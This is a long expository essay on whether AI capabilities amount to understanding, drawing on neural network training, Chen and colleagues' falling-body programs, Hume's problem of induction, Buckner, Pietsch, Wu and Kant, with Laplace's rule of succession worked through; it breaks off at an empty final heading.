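# Whether accumulating capabilities yields genuine understanding in AI systems

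## What counts as capability and what counts as understanding

Artificial intelligence systems that learn from very large amounts of data have gained abilities steadily for more than a decade. Whether these gains amount to understanding, or produce it, is the current form of an argument much older than computers. In the eighteenth century, David Hume traced knowledge of matters of fact to habits formed by repeated experience, and Immanuel Kant replied that no number of repeated cases yields a law that must hold. Much of today's argument about machines depends on the meanings of "capability" and "understanding", two words that people use loosely.

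A capability is something a system can reliably do, judged by its performance on tasks. Capabilities are usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but benchmarks quickly become too easy. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how language systems came close to full marks on two early tests, SQuAD and GLUE, much sooner than expected. Systems soon did the same on harder successors, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for high-school students.

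A test score counts right answers to one set of questions, but a capability also extends to questions outside that set. AI researchers mostly report the two as if they were the same, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that capability testing has become a field of its own while the notion of a model being able to do something has gone unexamined.

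Understanding is harder to define than capability. It is roughly a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, but accounts of what that grasp involves differ considerably. Knowing how AI systems acquire their abilities helps clarify the disagreement.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a computation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Nobody writes rules for the task into the network. Its output depends on how the units are connected and on the values of the weights, and training is the search for good values.

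For each training example, the network produces an output, and a loss function expresses the gap between that output and the correct one as a single number. An algorithm then works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that number, and shifts the weight slightly that way. The search repeats these steps over millions or billions of examples.

Suppose we are training a program with one weight, *w*, to predict how far an object falls in a vacuum in *t* seconds. The program uses the formula *d* = *w* × *t*², and *w* starts at 3. After 2 seconds the object has fallen 19.6 metres, but the program predicts 12, an error of 7.6. If the loss is the square of the error, its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × 4 × (12 − 19.6) = −60.8, so raising *w* will lower the loss. A step of one hundredth of that slope raises *w* to 3.608 and the prediction to about 14.4 metres. Further steps bring *w*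 close to 4.9, half the acceleration due to gravity. A person supplied the *t*² here, but a large network usually starts without any such formula, and many different settings of its weights may fit the same data.

A network could reach low error on its training examples by memorising them, so developers also test it on examples held back from training. If these come from the same source as the training data, success shows inductive generalisation, the extension of a rule from observed cases to unobserved ones, but only to similar cases. A harder test uses cases unlike anything in training. Millière and Buckner describe this difference using two terms from statistics. Interpolation is prediction in regions that the training data cover well, and extrapolation is prediction where the data give little or no support. A common sceptical view is that current systems interpolate well but extrapolate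 unreliably.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word or a fragment of a word. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each position in a text, the model computes the probability of every possible next token given all the earlier ones, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a good model assigns most of the probability to "be". The actual next token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text. To generate text, the model produces a token, adds it to the input and repeats.

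This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words. It yields a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with good responses and, in most cases, by reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses and makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from people's ratings of the answers. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, it often comes from an automatic check of the final result. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name, describes improvements in capability as increasingly due to this later training, called post-training.

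Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system built to predict tokens does nothing more than predict tokens. The argument overlooks the training that follows next-token prediction, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann compare evolution, which required only survival and reproduction but gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. The reply is sound, but it shows only that a simple objective can produce complex inner workings, not which inner workings a given model has.

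### Three claims about capability and understanding

People who say that a highly capable system "must understand" may mean any of three things. The first is that capability *constitutes* understanding, so that performing well enough over a wide enough range is all there is to understanding. The second is that capability is *evidence* of understanding, as a fever is evidence of infection. The third is that increasing capability *causes* understanding, because at some point the most efficient way for a system to reduce its error is to form an inner model of the subject.

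These claims need different support. If capability constitutes understanding, a sufficiently broad test establishes whether a system understands, and there is no causal link to explain. If capability is only evidence of understanding, the test can be wrong. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on an occasion, from competence, the underlying ability, and Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence that further facts can defeat. A system may succeed because test questions leaked into its training data or because a shallow pattern happens to match the right answers. It may also fail despite having the ability, because an incidental demand of the task interferes.

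A high exam mark is good evidence that a person understands a subject, because people's misunderstandings are fairly well known and examiners choose questions that expose them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the same exam is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands in the ways people do. A model that misunderstands in ways no human would can answer every question correctly and still lack the concept.

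The causal claim is that training a system to score well leads it to develop understanding. In a student, understanding normally comes first and produces the good marks, which is why the marks are evidence of it. The causal claim could be true even where tests are poor evidence, since a system that had formed an inner model and one that had memorised a great deal might score alike. A rising score therefore does not support the claim by itself. Its defenders need to show that something inside the system has changed, or that the system can now do things it could not do by relying on memorised cases.

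### What philosophers mean by understanding

Philosophers agree more about what understanding is than the debate over AI might suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge of single facts. Someone can see that it is raining without knowing why it rains, but understanding something requires grasping connections, especially how one thing depends on another. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate whether and how changing one part will affect the others. Many philosophers therefore emphasize the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) likewise starts from Wittgenstein's phrase for understanding, "seeing connections".

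Beyond that, philosophers disagree. Some hold that grasping a connection takes a special ability to manipulate it in thought and draw new inferences from it; others, such as Kareem Khalifa, reply that it takes only the abilities that ordinary knowledge already requires. They also dispute whether an understanding must be strictly true, whether it matters how someone acquired it, and whether it requires conscious experience. All of these disputes apply to machines as well.

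### Inner model or ability: the case of falling bodies

In *Machine understanding*, a joint work of philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer the most useful framework for sorting the options. They ask for precision about the system, the target it is supposed to understand, and the relation between them that counts as understanding. "Does AI understand language?" is too vague to answer because the system might be one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it, and the target might be English syntax or the meanings of words.

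There are two core accounts of the relation itself. On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, whether its representations, its algorithms, or a world model. A world model is an internal structure that mirrors how a domain works and that the system uses to produce its outputs. On an *ability-based* account, understanding is a pattern of successful performance, whatever produces it. Either account can add a requirement about the system's history or subjective experience.

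Chen and colleagues test each account on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of observations and returns the distance recorded there. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, which affected the distances recorded in LOOK-UP's table.

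On a model-based account, EQUATION has the deeper understanding despite its lower score, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time and includes *g* as a separate quantity. If the Earth's gravity is replaced with the Moon's, about 1.6 metres per second squared, the formula gives 3.2 metres for a two-second fall. Nothing in LOOK-UP corresponds to gravity, so it can't be adjusted in the same way.

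One might object that the formula is false for any object falling through air, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Some hold that idealisations such as the frictionless plane can give understanding even though they are inaccurate. Others say the understanding comes only from the accurate part of the idealisation. Both sides can credit EQUATION with some grasp of falling bodies, and neither has to treat the seven missing points as decisive.

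On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which performance counts. If the standard is the test score, LOOK-UP scores higher, 83 to 76. But few researchers who use benchmarks care only about the questions on the list, and a new question reverses the result. When asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has entries only for whole seconds. An ability-based account that requires generalisation therefore favours EQUATION, though for a different reason from the model-based account. The two accounts may also be less independent than they look, because whoever designs the new questions must decide which changes should affect the answer, and that requires a view of how the domain works, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

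Ability-based accounts are limited because a finite set of successes never determines how far an ability extends. A system that correctly predicts how objects fall in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. This is one reason researchers examine a system's internal structure. Model-based accounts must specify which internal structures count as understanding, and a structure that doesn't help the system perform hardly counts. A person whose brain encoded Newton's law but who constantly misapplied it would not seem to understand gravitation.

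Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers tested whether a pattern of activity inside a model affects its output. The researchers had found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. That alone might have been a mere correlation. But when they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, though not that the model understands bridges in any demanding sense.

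Hybrid accounts require both structure and success. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and its target, and reliable prediction. He concludes that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn only weakly unifies its subject.

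If understanding also requires the right kind of history, it matters where each program's contents came from. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they tie it directly to real falling objects, friction included, and it might count as understanding something narrow, though hardly gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION's formula came from, so two people may disagree about the programs only because they imagine different origins for them. Philosophers have argued over a similar case in humans. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and he thinks the reader could come to understand the period. Critics such as Duncan Pritchard deny that anyone can come to understand something through that sort of luck.

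Requiring experience for understanding does not settle whether the two programs understand. The requirement is most appealing when the thing to be understood is another person's grief or love, and seems least suited to mechanics. The *feeling* of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands, since people readily feel that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift and turn out to be wrong.

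EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP on most of these standards, and LOOK-UP clearly wins only on the raw score. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from a benchmark score. But the example does not settle what to conclude about actual networks, because in the example we know in advance what each program contains. We do not know this about a trained network, whose billions of weights might amount to a vast table, a compact rule, or a mix of both.

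### The positions in the dispute

Hume held that our expectations about matters of fact come only from repeated experience, through habit. Kant held that experience can show that a rule has had no exceptions so far, but never that it can have none. Kantian critics of present AI say that learning machines lack the basic concepts, or the unity of a single judging thinker, that Kant thought experience requires. Some philosophers of science also argue that the same data may fit several rival explanations equally well, so choosing among them requires something besides data. Sceptics who draw on John Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's look-up machine, imaginary systems that answer well without seeming to understand, hold that capability, however great, is not understanding. Their opponents hold that enough capability brings understanding, and are encouraged by the steady fall in prediction error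 as models and their training data grow.

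## Hume: learning from repeated experience

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume divides everything people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include arithmetic and geometry. Thought alone can establish that three times five is half of thirty, and denying it is a contradiction. A matter of fact, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, can be denied without contradiction, so nobody can prove it by pure reasoning.

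Many of our factual beliefs are about things we neither perceive now nor remember. A man believes that his friend is in France because the friend sent him a letter. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. Both infer a cause from its effect, and Hume thinks all reasoning about unobserved facts relies on cause and effect. He therefore asks how we come to know what causes what.

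Hume argues that we learn about causes and effects only from experience. Adam, newly created and with perfect powers of reason, could not have worked out from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would drown him. This is harder to accept for something as familiar as one billiard ball striking another than for things we remember learning about. But a person who had never seen a collision could not tell from studying the first ball that the second would move. For all he knew, both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back. We feel that we could have predicted the outcome without experience only because we have watched objects collide since infancy, and the habit is now too strong for us to notice.

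Mathematics does not remove this dependence on experience. The formula *d* = ½*gt*² gives the distance an object falls in two seconds, but we could not have learned by calculation that objects fall, or that the distance grows with the square of the time. Hume makes the same point about the law of momentum. Geometry helps engineers apply the law to a machine, but people had to discover it by observation.

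### Why the past does not prove the future

Suppose all the bread I have eaten has nourished me, and I conclude that the next loaf will too. The conclusion follows only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume finds that neither of the two available kinds of argument can prove this assumption.

We can't demonstrate that the future will resemble the past, because a demonstration would have to show that denying this is contradictory. We can easily conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. It would be circular to argue from experience that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, since that argument already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Concluding only that the future will *probably* resemble the past doesn't help, because probable reasoning about facts relies on the same assumption.

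Hume argues that even if experience taught us which inner constitution makes bread nourishing, we would still have to infer from the colour and texture of a new loaf that it has the same constitution as the old ones.

Testing a neural network on examples held back from training does not avoid Hume's circularity either, because the result predicts later performance well only if later cases resemble those already collected.

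Hume also argues that, in practice, we don't form expectations from experience by reasoning. Eggs look alike, but nobody expects them all to taste the same, and we become confident about a particular kind of event only after a long run of uniform trials. If the inference were reasoning, he says, one case should support it as well as a hundred identical cases. A statistician would answer that a hundred cases rule out more alternatives than one does, though the calculation assumes a stable process behind them all. Hume's other example is a child who burns a hand on a candle and afterwards avoids candles. Philosophers have failed to find an argument that justifies this inference, so it would be odd to suppose that the child relies on one.

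These examples are about how people infer, whereas the charge of circularity is about whether anything justifies the inference. Someone could accept everything Hume says about children and still hope for a justification. Hume did not think the lack of one should change anybody's behaviour, and wrote that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience.

### Custom and the idea of necessity

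In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume argues that we draw conclusions about the future from past experience through custom, or habit. After we have often found flame and heat together, seeing a flame makes us expect heat, without any argument.

Custom explains what we expect, but people also think that a cause *must* produce its effect. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, Hume asks where this idea of necessity comes from. He holds that all our ideas are copies of earlier impressions, meaning sensations or feelings. So if we have a genuine idea of necessity, it should be a copy of some impression.

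A single collision gives us no such impression. We see one ball move and then the other, but we see nothing that binds the two motions together. Hume also denies that we get the idea from our own will, although we seem to feel a power when we raise an arm. If we really felt this power, he argues, we would know why the will can move the fingers but not the liver. A person whose arm has just become paralysed may try to move it with the same sense of command as a healthy person. And the will acts on the arm only through muscles and nerves, which most people use without knowing anything about them.

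Repetition is the remaining possible source of the idea of necessary connexion. The hundredth collision contains nothing that the first one lacked, so repetition cannot have revealed a new feature of the balls. Events in themselves, Hume writes, "seem conjoined, but never connected". Repetition has changed the observer, who now feels his mind pass from seeing the first ball move to expecting the second to move. This felt transition is the impression Hume was looking for, and the idea of necessary connexion is its copy.

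He accordingly defines a cause in two ways. The first is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. The second is an object followed by another, where the appearance of the first always makes the mind think of the second. He adds to the first definition, as if restating it, that without the first object the second would never have existed, but this is a much stronger condition. A falling barometer may regularly come before a storm, but holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm. The stronger condition is close to the question "What if things had been different?", which many philosophers treat as the test of understanding. A habit formed only by watching barometers and storms could satisfy both of Hume's official definitions and still lead to the wrong answer to that question.

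### Better and worse habits

Hume considered some habits better than others. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. The man knows from experience that the iron will hold, but he trembles because he associates such heights with falling. Hume explains national prejudice similarly, as a rule that people form rashly and keep even when they meet individuals who contradict it.

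Hume's remedy is a set of eight more careful rules, which he gives in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*. Some state what a cause is, for instance that it comes before its effect and constantly accompanies it. Others are instructions for finding one. If several different objects produce the same effect, we should look for a quality they share. If two similar objects produce different effects, the explanation must be some difference between them. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, suggests that these are the reflective rules Hume had earlier contrasted with the "unphilosophical" ones of ordinary people.

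One of the rules, that the same cause always produces the same effect, allows a careful experimenter to generalise from a single trial. This seems to conflict with Hume's claim that habit requires repetition. Hume explains that the experimenter has already learned from a great many cases to expect like objects to behave alike, and applies that habit to the single trial. This explanation fits an adult better than it fits the child with the candle.

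Hume's rules themselves come from experience, so correcting a habit requires no other source of knowledge. An image classifier that has seen wolves only in snow may label any dog in snow a wolf. Further training on dogs in snow and wolves on grass would correct this habit, much as the rules recommend.

This gives the empiricist a powerful reply to anyone who says that a machine has merely learned regularities. The critic usually means that the machine has no insight into why things must happen as they do, but if Hume is right, humans have none either. A physicist can explain the collision of billiard balls by more general laws, but has learned those laws from experience and cannot say why they must hold. Hume thought that elasticity and gravity were probably as far as explanation would ever go. He also thought that infants and animals learn what things do in the same way as adults, by observing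 the effects. On this view, if a learner forms its expectations from experience, adjusts them as evidence comes in and corrects its hasty generalisations, it has everything that human understanding involves.

Kant rejected the premise that habit is all we have. Even if Hume is right, the argument shows only that a machine *could* lack nothing that people have. Whether a particular network's habits are as good as a person's is an empirical question. Any set of cases also resemble one another in countless ways, and a learner has to extend the right resemblance to new cases, a problem Nelson Goodman later sharpened.

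### Buckner on networks and abstraction

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2024), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep neural networks vindicate a moderate empiricism, which holds that knowledge of any particular domain comes from experience. This view allows inborn faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, provided they serve all subjects alike, so it does not treat the mind as a blank slate. Its opponents, the nativists, think humans are born with some knowledge of particular domains, such as physical objects, number or other minds.

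Critics of empiricism have long doubted that such faculties could produce general concepts. John Locke wrote of a general idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene, and George Berkeley objected that nobody can form such an image. Hume agreed with Berkeley. He thought that we picture one particular triangle and that habit brings others to mind when we need them. If we picture an equilateral triangle and start to say that all triangles have equal angles, we think of a scalene one and realize we are wrong. But he admitted that he could not explain how the mind finds the right example at the right moment.

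Buckner thinks image-recognition networks supply a mechanism, which he calls transformational abstraction. The network converts an image, step by step, into forms that vary less and less with irrelevant details such as position, angle or lighting. In a typical network, a small filter first scans the image for a simple pattern, such as a vertical edge, and records how strongly each location matches. Pooling then keeps only the strongest match in each neighbourhood. If the matches at four adjacent locations are 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, pooling returns 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the matches become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and pooling still returns 0.9. Later layers do the same with combinations of edges, then with combinations of those. After many rounds, pictures of chairs that have few pixels in common can produce similar activity. The network then treats them as one kind without storing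 an image of a chair in general.

This answers the charge that empiricists have no account of abstraction. It is weaker as evidence about where human knowledge comes from, since a network that learns without inborn knowledge of objects does not show that children learn that way. A nativist can also point out that engineers chose the pooling operation, which builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves. Buckner can reply that this assumption is general-purpose because it holds for chairs, faces and handwriting. Much of the disagreement depends on how general a built-in assumption must be before it stops counting as knowledge of a domain.

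### Pietsch on learning from differences

Transformational abstraction explains how a learner groups cases together. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch examines how a language model then learns from those cases. He distinguishes enumerative induction, in which confidence grows with the number of similar cases, from variational induction, in which it grows with their variety. His example is an unfamiliar room with several light switches. Pressing the same switch a hundred times is less informative than changing one switch at a time and seeing which light responds. A switch is a difference maker for a light if changing the switch changes the light, and an indifference maker if the light stays as it was. The method requires everything else that might matter to stay fixed, a condition Pietsch calls homogeneity.

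He claims that training a language model has the same logic. Suppose, to adapt his example, that the training text contains these four sentences, and the model has to predict the last word of each:

- The German for the word "dog" is "Hund".
- The German for the token "dog" is "Hund".
- The French for the word "dog" is "chien".
- The German for the word "cat" is "Katze".

Replacing "word" with "token" doesn't change the answer, but replacing either "dog" or "German" does. A model that ignores "German" will get at least one sentence wrong, which raises its loss. Training lowers the loss, so it tends to push the model towards using the words that matter. A single unit in a network can represent the combination of "dog" and "German". Let *x*₁ be 1 if "dog" is present and 0 otherwise, and define *x*₂ the same way for "German". A unit that computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both words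 are present and 0 otherwise.

In real text, the preceding words rarely determine the next one, so the model learns probabilities. If one word follows a certain phrase in two thirds of cases and another follows in the remaining third, a model that assigns probability *x* to the first word and 1 − *x* to the second has an average loss of −⅔ ln *x* − ⅓ ln(1 − *x*). This is about 0.69 when *x* is ½ and 0.84 when *x* is 0.9, with a minimum of about 0.64 when *x* is ⅔. Pietsch shows that the standard loss function is always lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Hume described something similar in the *Treatise*, where a die with one mark on four faces and another on two makes us expect the first mark more strongly.

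Pietsch traces variational induction to medieval scholars, Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill, but it also has a precedent in Hume's rule about similar objects with different effects. As further support, Pietsch notes that developers usually delete duplicate sentences from the training text, and that researchers at Google found this speeds up training and improves the models. If models learned from repetition itself, deleting duplicates should make them worse. This evidence counts only against exact repetition, because a pattern that recurs in new contexts is both repeated and varied.

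The four sentences show what training can achieve when the data vary in the right way. With only two sentences, one pairing "word", "dog" and "German" with "Hund" and the other pairing "token", "cat" and "French" with "chat", training could not isolate which of the three changes made the difference. Pietsch acknowledges this, and also that training may settle on a poor solution. A more basic difference is that someone testing light switches chooses which one to change, whereas a model in pretraining depends on the variation in its text. Pietsch says the success of language models justifies, in hindsight, assuming that the text meets the homogeneity condition. But a model could also answer many questions correctly by memorizing similar sentences, so success alone is weak support for his account of how it succeeds.

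Pietsch's claim that variational induction finds "necessary" relationships is compatible with Hume's argument, though it may sound like something Hume denied. For Pietsch, a causal relationship is essentially one that lets us manipulate the outcome. Hume denied only that we perceive a tie that makes the outcome inevitable.

### Where the idea of a cause comes from

Both successors keep Hume's account of how experience shapes expectations, but neither relies on the felt transition from which he derived the idea of necessity. In the preprint *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) argues that this transition has no counterpart in theories that treat learning simply as updating probabilities.

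Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose a learner gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that striking a ball makes it move and that balls sometimes move on their own. She strikes a ball and it moves. If this had a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second, the probability of the first rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. She can use this calculation to decide how confident to be that striking *makes* the ball move, but it does not explain how she got the idea of one thing making another happen, which was part of the hypothesis from the start. Updating redistributes probability over a fixed set of possibilities and cannot add a new one. For Hume, as Wu reads him, this idea comes from the feeling of being carried from one event to another that usually accompanies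 it.

The best counterexample Wu considers is a computer model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011). It starts with a symbol that has no meaning and learns laws that give the symbol the role of an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside. Wu accepts that the model really learns a causal concept. But the model has built-in detectors for cues such as one object launching another, and it doesn't explain why a person who watches a collision experiences the second motion as *having* to happen.

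Experiments on perception also challenge Hume's account. Leslie and Keeble (1987) found that infants reacted differently to a swap of the two objects' roles in a launching event than to the same swap in a similar but delayed event. People may therefore perceive something causal in a single collision, where Hume said there was no relevant impression. Wu replies that such sensitivity is not insight into necessity, and leaves open whether perception or felt habit better explains our idea of it. The case for felt habit also depends on Hume's view that such an idea must copy an impression. Philosophers who think a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning can explain the idea without that feeling.

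Wu's second objection to relying on updating, which does not depend on feelings, is that a system can update correctly and still fail to use what it has learned. Two systems might receive a 0 or a 1 and have to either repeat or reverse it, according to a hidden rule. One example is enough to identify the rule, and both systems then report its probability correctly. But when they have to apply the rule, one follows it while the other always repeats the input, and so fails whenever the rule is to reverse. Correct predictions on one kind of question may therefore be weak evidence of what a system can do with the same information elsewhere.

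The argument is less sceptical about language models than it may appear. Wu cites work by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026) in which small networks of the kind used in language models came very close to the correct Bayesian probabilities on controlled tasks. A model that learns only from text learns about the world through reports, which can misrepresent how often things happen. In the text-only models that Paik and colleagues (2021) tested, the associations between objects and colours matched how often people mention the colours more closely than they matched people's judgements of the colours. But reports can also contain measurements and experimental results, and Wu does not deny that a model can gain causal knowledge from them.

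Wu leaves open whether a language model has the idea of necessity in Hume's sense. On Hume's account, a learner can acquire the idea in one domain and apply it in another, so a model could have it without ever having seen a billiard ball. If a model felt a transition between words that regularly occur together, it could in principle get the idea from that feeling. Accurate prediction does not show whether a model has such a feeling.

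Hume's argument therefore doesn't show that a machine with good habits has everything humans have. He denied that we have any insight into necessity, but he thought we have a feeling in its place, which a machine may lack. The feeling adds nothing to our knowledge of the billiard balls, so a machine without it could predict them just as well. It matters only if understanding a cause requires getting the idea of necessity from this feeling, as Hume thought we do. Researchers could look for the feeling in a network's workings if it is simply a certain way in which one state of a system leads to another, but if it has to be conscious, no test of prediction will show whether a machine has it.

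## Kant: why repeated cases never add up to a law

Kant agreed with Hume that nobody sees one billiard ball compel another to move. But he thought that a feeling produced by habit could not account for the concept of a cause. Someone who says that the sun warms a stone is claiming that the stone *has* to get warm, while a habit reflects only what has usually happened. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that we need the idea of necessary connection to experience objects and events at all, so we do not get it from experience.

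### What Kant accepted and what he rejected

Kant once held a view close to Hume's. Graciela De Pierris and Michael Friedman trace the change in *Kant and Hume on Causality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). In a 1763 essay, Kant said he could see how a conclusion follows from a concept that already contains it, but not how one thing could bring about something quite different, as when a moving body sets another in motion. Three years later he wrote that only experience can teach us what causes what.

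Kant never took back the negative half of this. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), a shorter presentation of the main ideas of the *Critique*, he grants that reason gives us no insight into how the existence of one thing could make the existence of another necessary, and that observed sequences alone would give us only a habit of expectation.

Kant rejected Hume's division of knowledge into relations of ideas and matters of fact, and sorted judgments in two ways instead of one. A judgment is *analytic* if its predicate is already part of its subject, as in "all bodies are extended", and *synthetic* if it adds something, as in "all bodies are heavy". Separately, a judgment is *a priori* if it does not derive from experience. Hume's scheme leaves no room for judgments that are both synthetic and a priori, which would give us knowledge about the world that we did not learn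 from experience. Kant thought mathematics was full of such judgments, and that "every alteration has a cause" was another.

Kant says in the *Prolegomena* that he is asking what experience contains, and he leaves the question of how it develops to psychology. A priori does not mean inborn, so Kant could accept, without changing his argument, that a child might take years to form a clear concept of cause.

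### Comparative and strict universality

In the introduction to the second edition of the *Critique* (1787), Kant distinguishes two ways a rule can be universal. A rule we learn from experience, such as "all bodies are heavy", has only *comparative universality*. Properly stated, it means that "so far as we have observed until now, no exception has been found". A rule has *strict universality* if we think of it as allowing no possible exception.

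More observations make a comparative rule more useful, but in Kant's view they never turn it into a strict one. Experience teaches us how things are, but not that they couldn't be otherwise. So if we have strictly universal knowledge, it must come from another source.

Hume could accept all of that and conclude that we have no strictly universal knowledge of facts. Kant replies that a concept derived from custom would not be the concept of cause, since necessity is part of what "cause" means. This is a weak answer to Hume, who set out to explain why people *think* they have such a concept, so Kant needs a separate argument that we can't do without the concept.

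### What repeated successes do to the probability of a law

We can use probability theory to check part of the idea that comparative universality turns into strict universality by degrees, with ten cases giving weak support and a million giving something close to proof.

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and a learner begins by treating all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is a uniform prior. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then the average of *pⁿ* over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + 1 successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next trial succeeds after *n* successes:

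P(next succeeds | *n* successes) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule of succession in the eighteenth century. The philosopher John Norton illustrates it with sunrises. If the sun has risen on ten mornings out of ten, the probability that it rises on the next is 11/12, and after ten thousand mornings it is about 0.9999.

But a law covers every future case, and the next one is only the first of them. The same division gives the probability that the next *m* trials all succeed:

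P(next *m* all succeed | *n* successes) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For any fixed *n*, this probability falls towards 0 as *m* grows. After *n* successes in a row, the chance that the next *n* + 1 trials will all succeed is exactly one half. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call it apparently counterintuitive that Laplace's rule gives the universal generalisation a probability of zero.

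The difficulty also arises with finite collections. If an urn holds 9,999 balls and the first 99 we draw are black, the corresponding rule gives a probability of only 100/10,000, or 1%, that all the balls are black. According to Zabell (1989), people in the early twentieth century saw results like this as a serious setback to hopes of justifying induction by probability. These results also prompted Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch to look for a better starting assumption.

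The problem comes from the uniform prior, which spreads the learner's confidence over infinitely many values of *p*. The single value *p* = 1, which represents an exceptionless rule, therefore has zero probability, and Bayes's theorem can never raise a probability that starts at zero.

Now suppose the learner gives a probability of ½ to the law that every trial succeeds, and spreads the other half uniformly as before. If the law is true, the probability of *n* successes in a row is 1. If it is false, the probability is 1/(*n* + 1). By Bayes's theorem,

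P(law | *n* successes) = ½ / (½ + ½ × 1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The fraction is the same as in Laplace's rule, but it is now the probability of the law, and it tends to 1. After only ten successes, the two learners already disagree enormously about the long run:

| Further trials that must all succeed | Uniform prior | Prior of ½ on the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| 11 | 0.500 | 0.958 |
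| 100 | 0.099 | 0.925 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.918 |
| all future trials | 0 | 0.917 |

The prior can be much lower than ½. A learner who initially gives the law a 1% probability will give it about 50% after 99 successes and 99% after 9,999.

Both learners saw the same ten successes, so the difference between them comes entirely from what they assumed before seeing the data. In machine learning, an *inductive bias* is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to others that fit its data equally well. Few neural networks contain an explicit prior, but their design can have a similar effect. For example, pooling can make a network treat a shifted edge as the same edge.

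This supports Kant only up to a point. He was right that repeated cases do not produce a law unless the learner contributes something. But evidence can overturn a prior, and a single failed trial would reduce the law's probability from 0.917 to 0. Kant did not think of the causal principle as a strong prior, and he thought no observation could count against it.

A learner could be certain that every case will succeed without knowing that every case must. Philosophers of science often illustrate this gap with two kinds of metal sphere. There has probably never been a solid gold sphere a kilometre across, and there may never be one. The same is true of uranium-235, but a uranium sphere of that size is impossible, because it would explode long before it grew that large. It may therefore hold for the whole history of the universe that no sphere of either metal is a kilometre across, and a complete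 list of spheres would not show which of the two generalisations *must* hold. A Humean can explain the difference by saying that only the uranium generalisation follows from much broader regularities in physics. Kant thought that no regularity, however broad, would be enough to explain why something must hold.

### The sun and the stone

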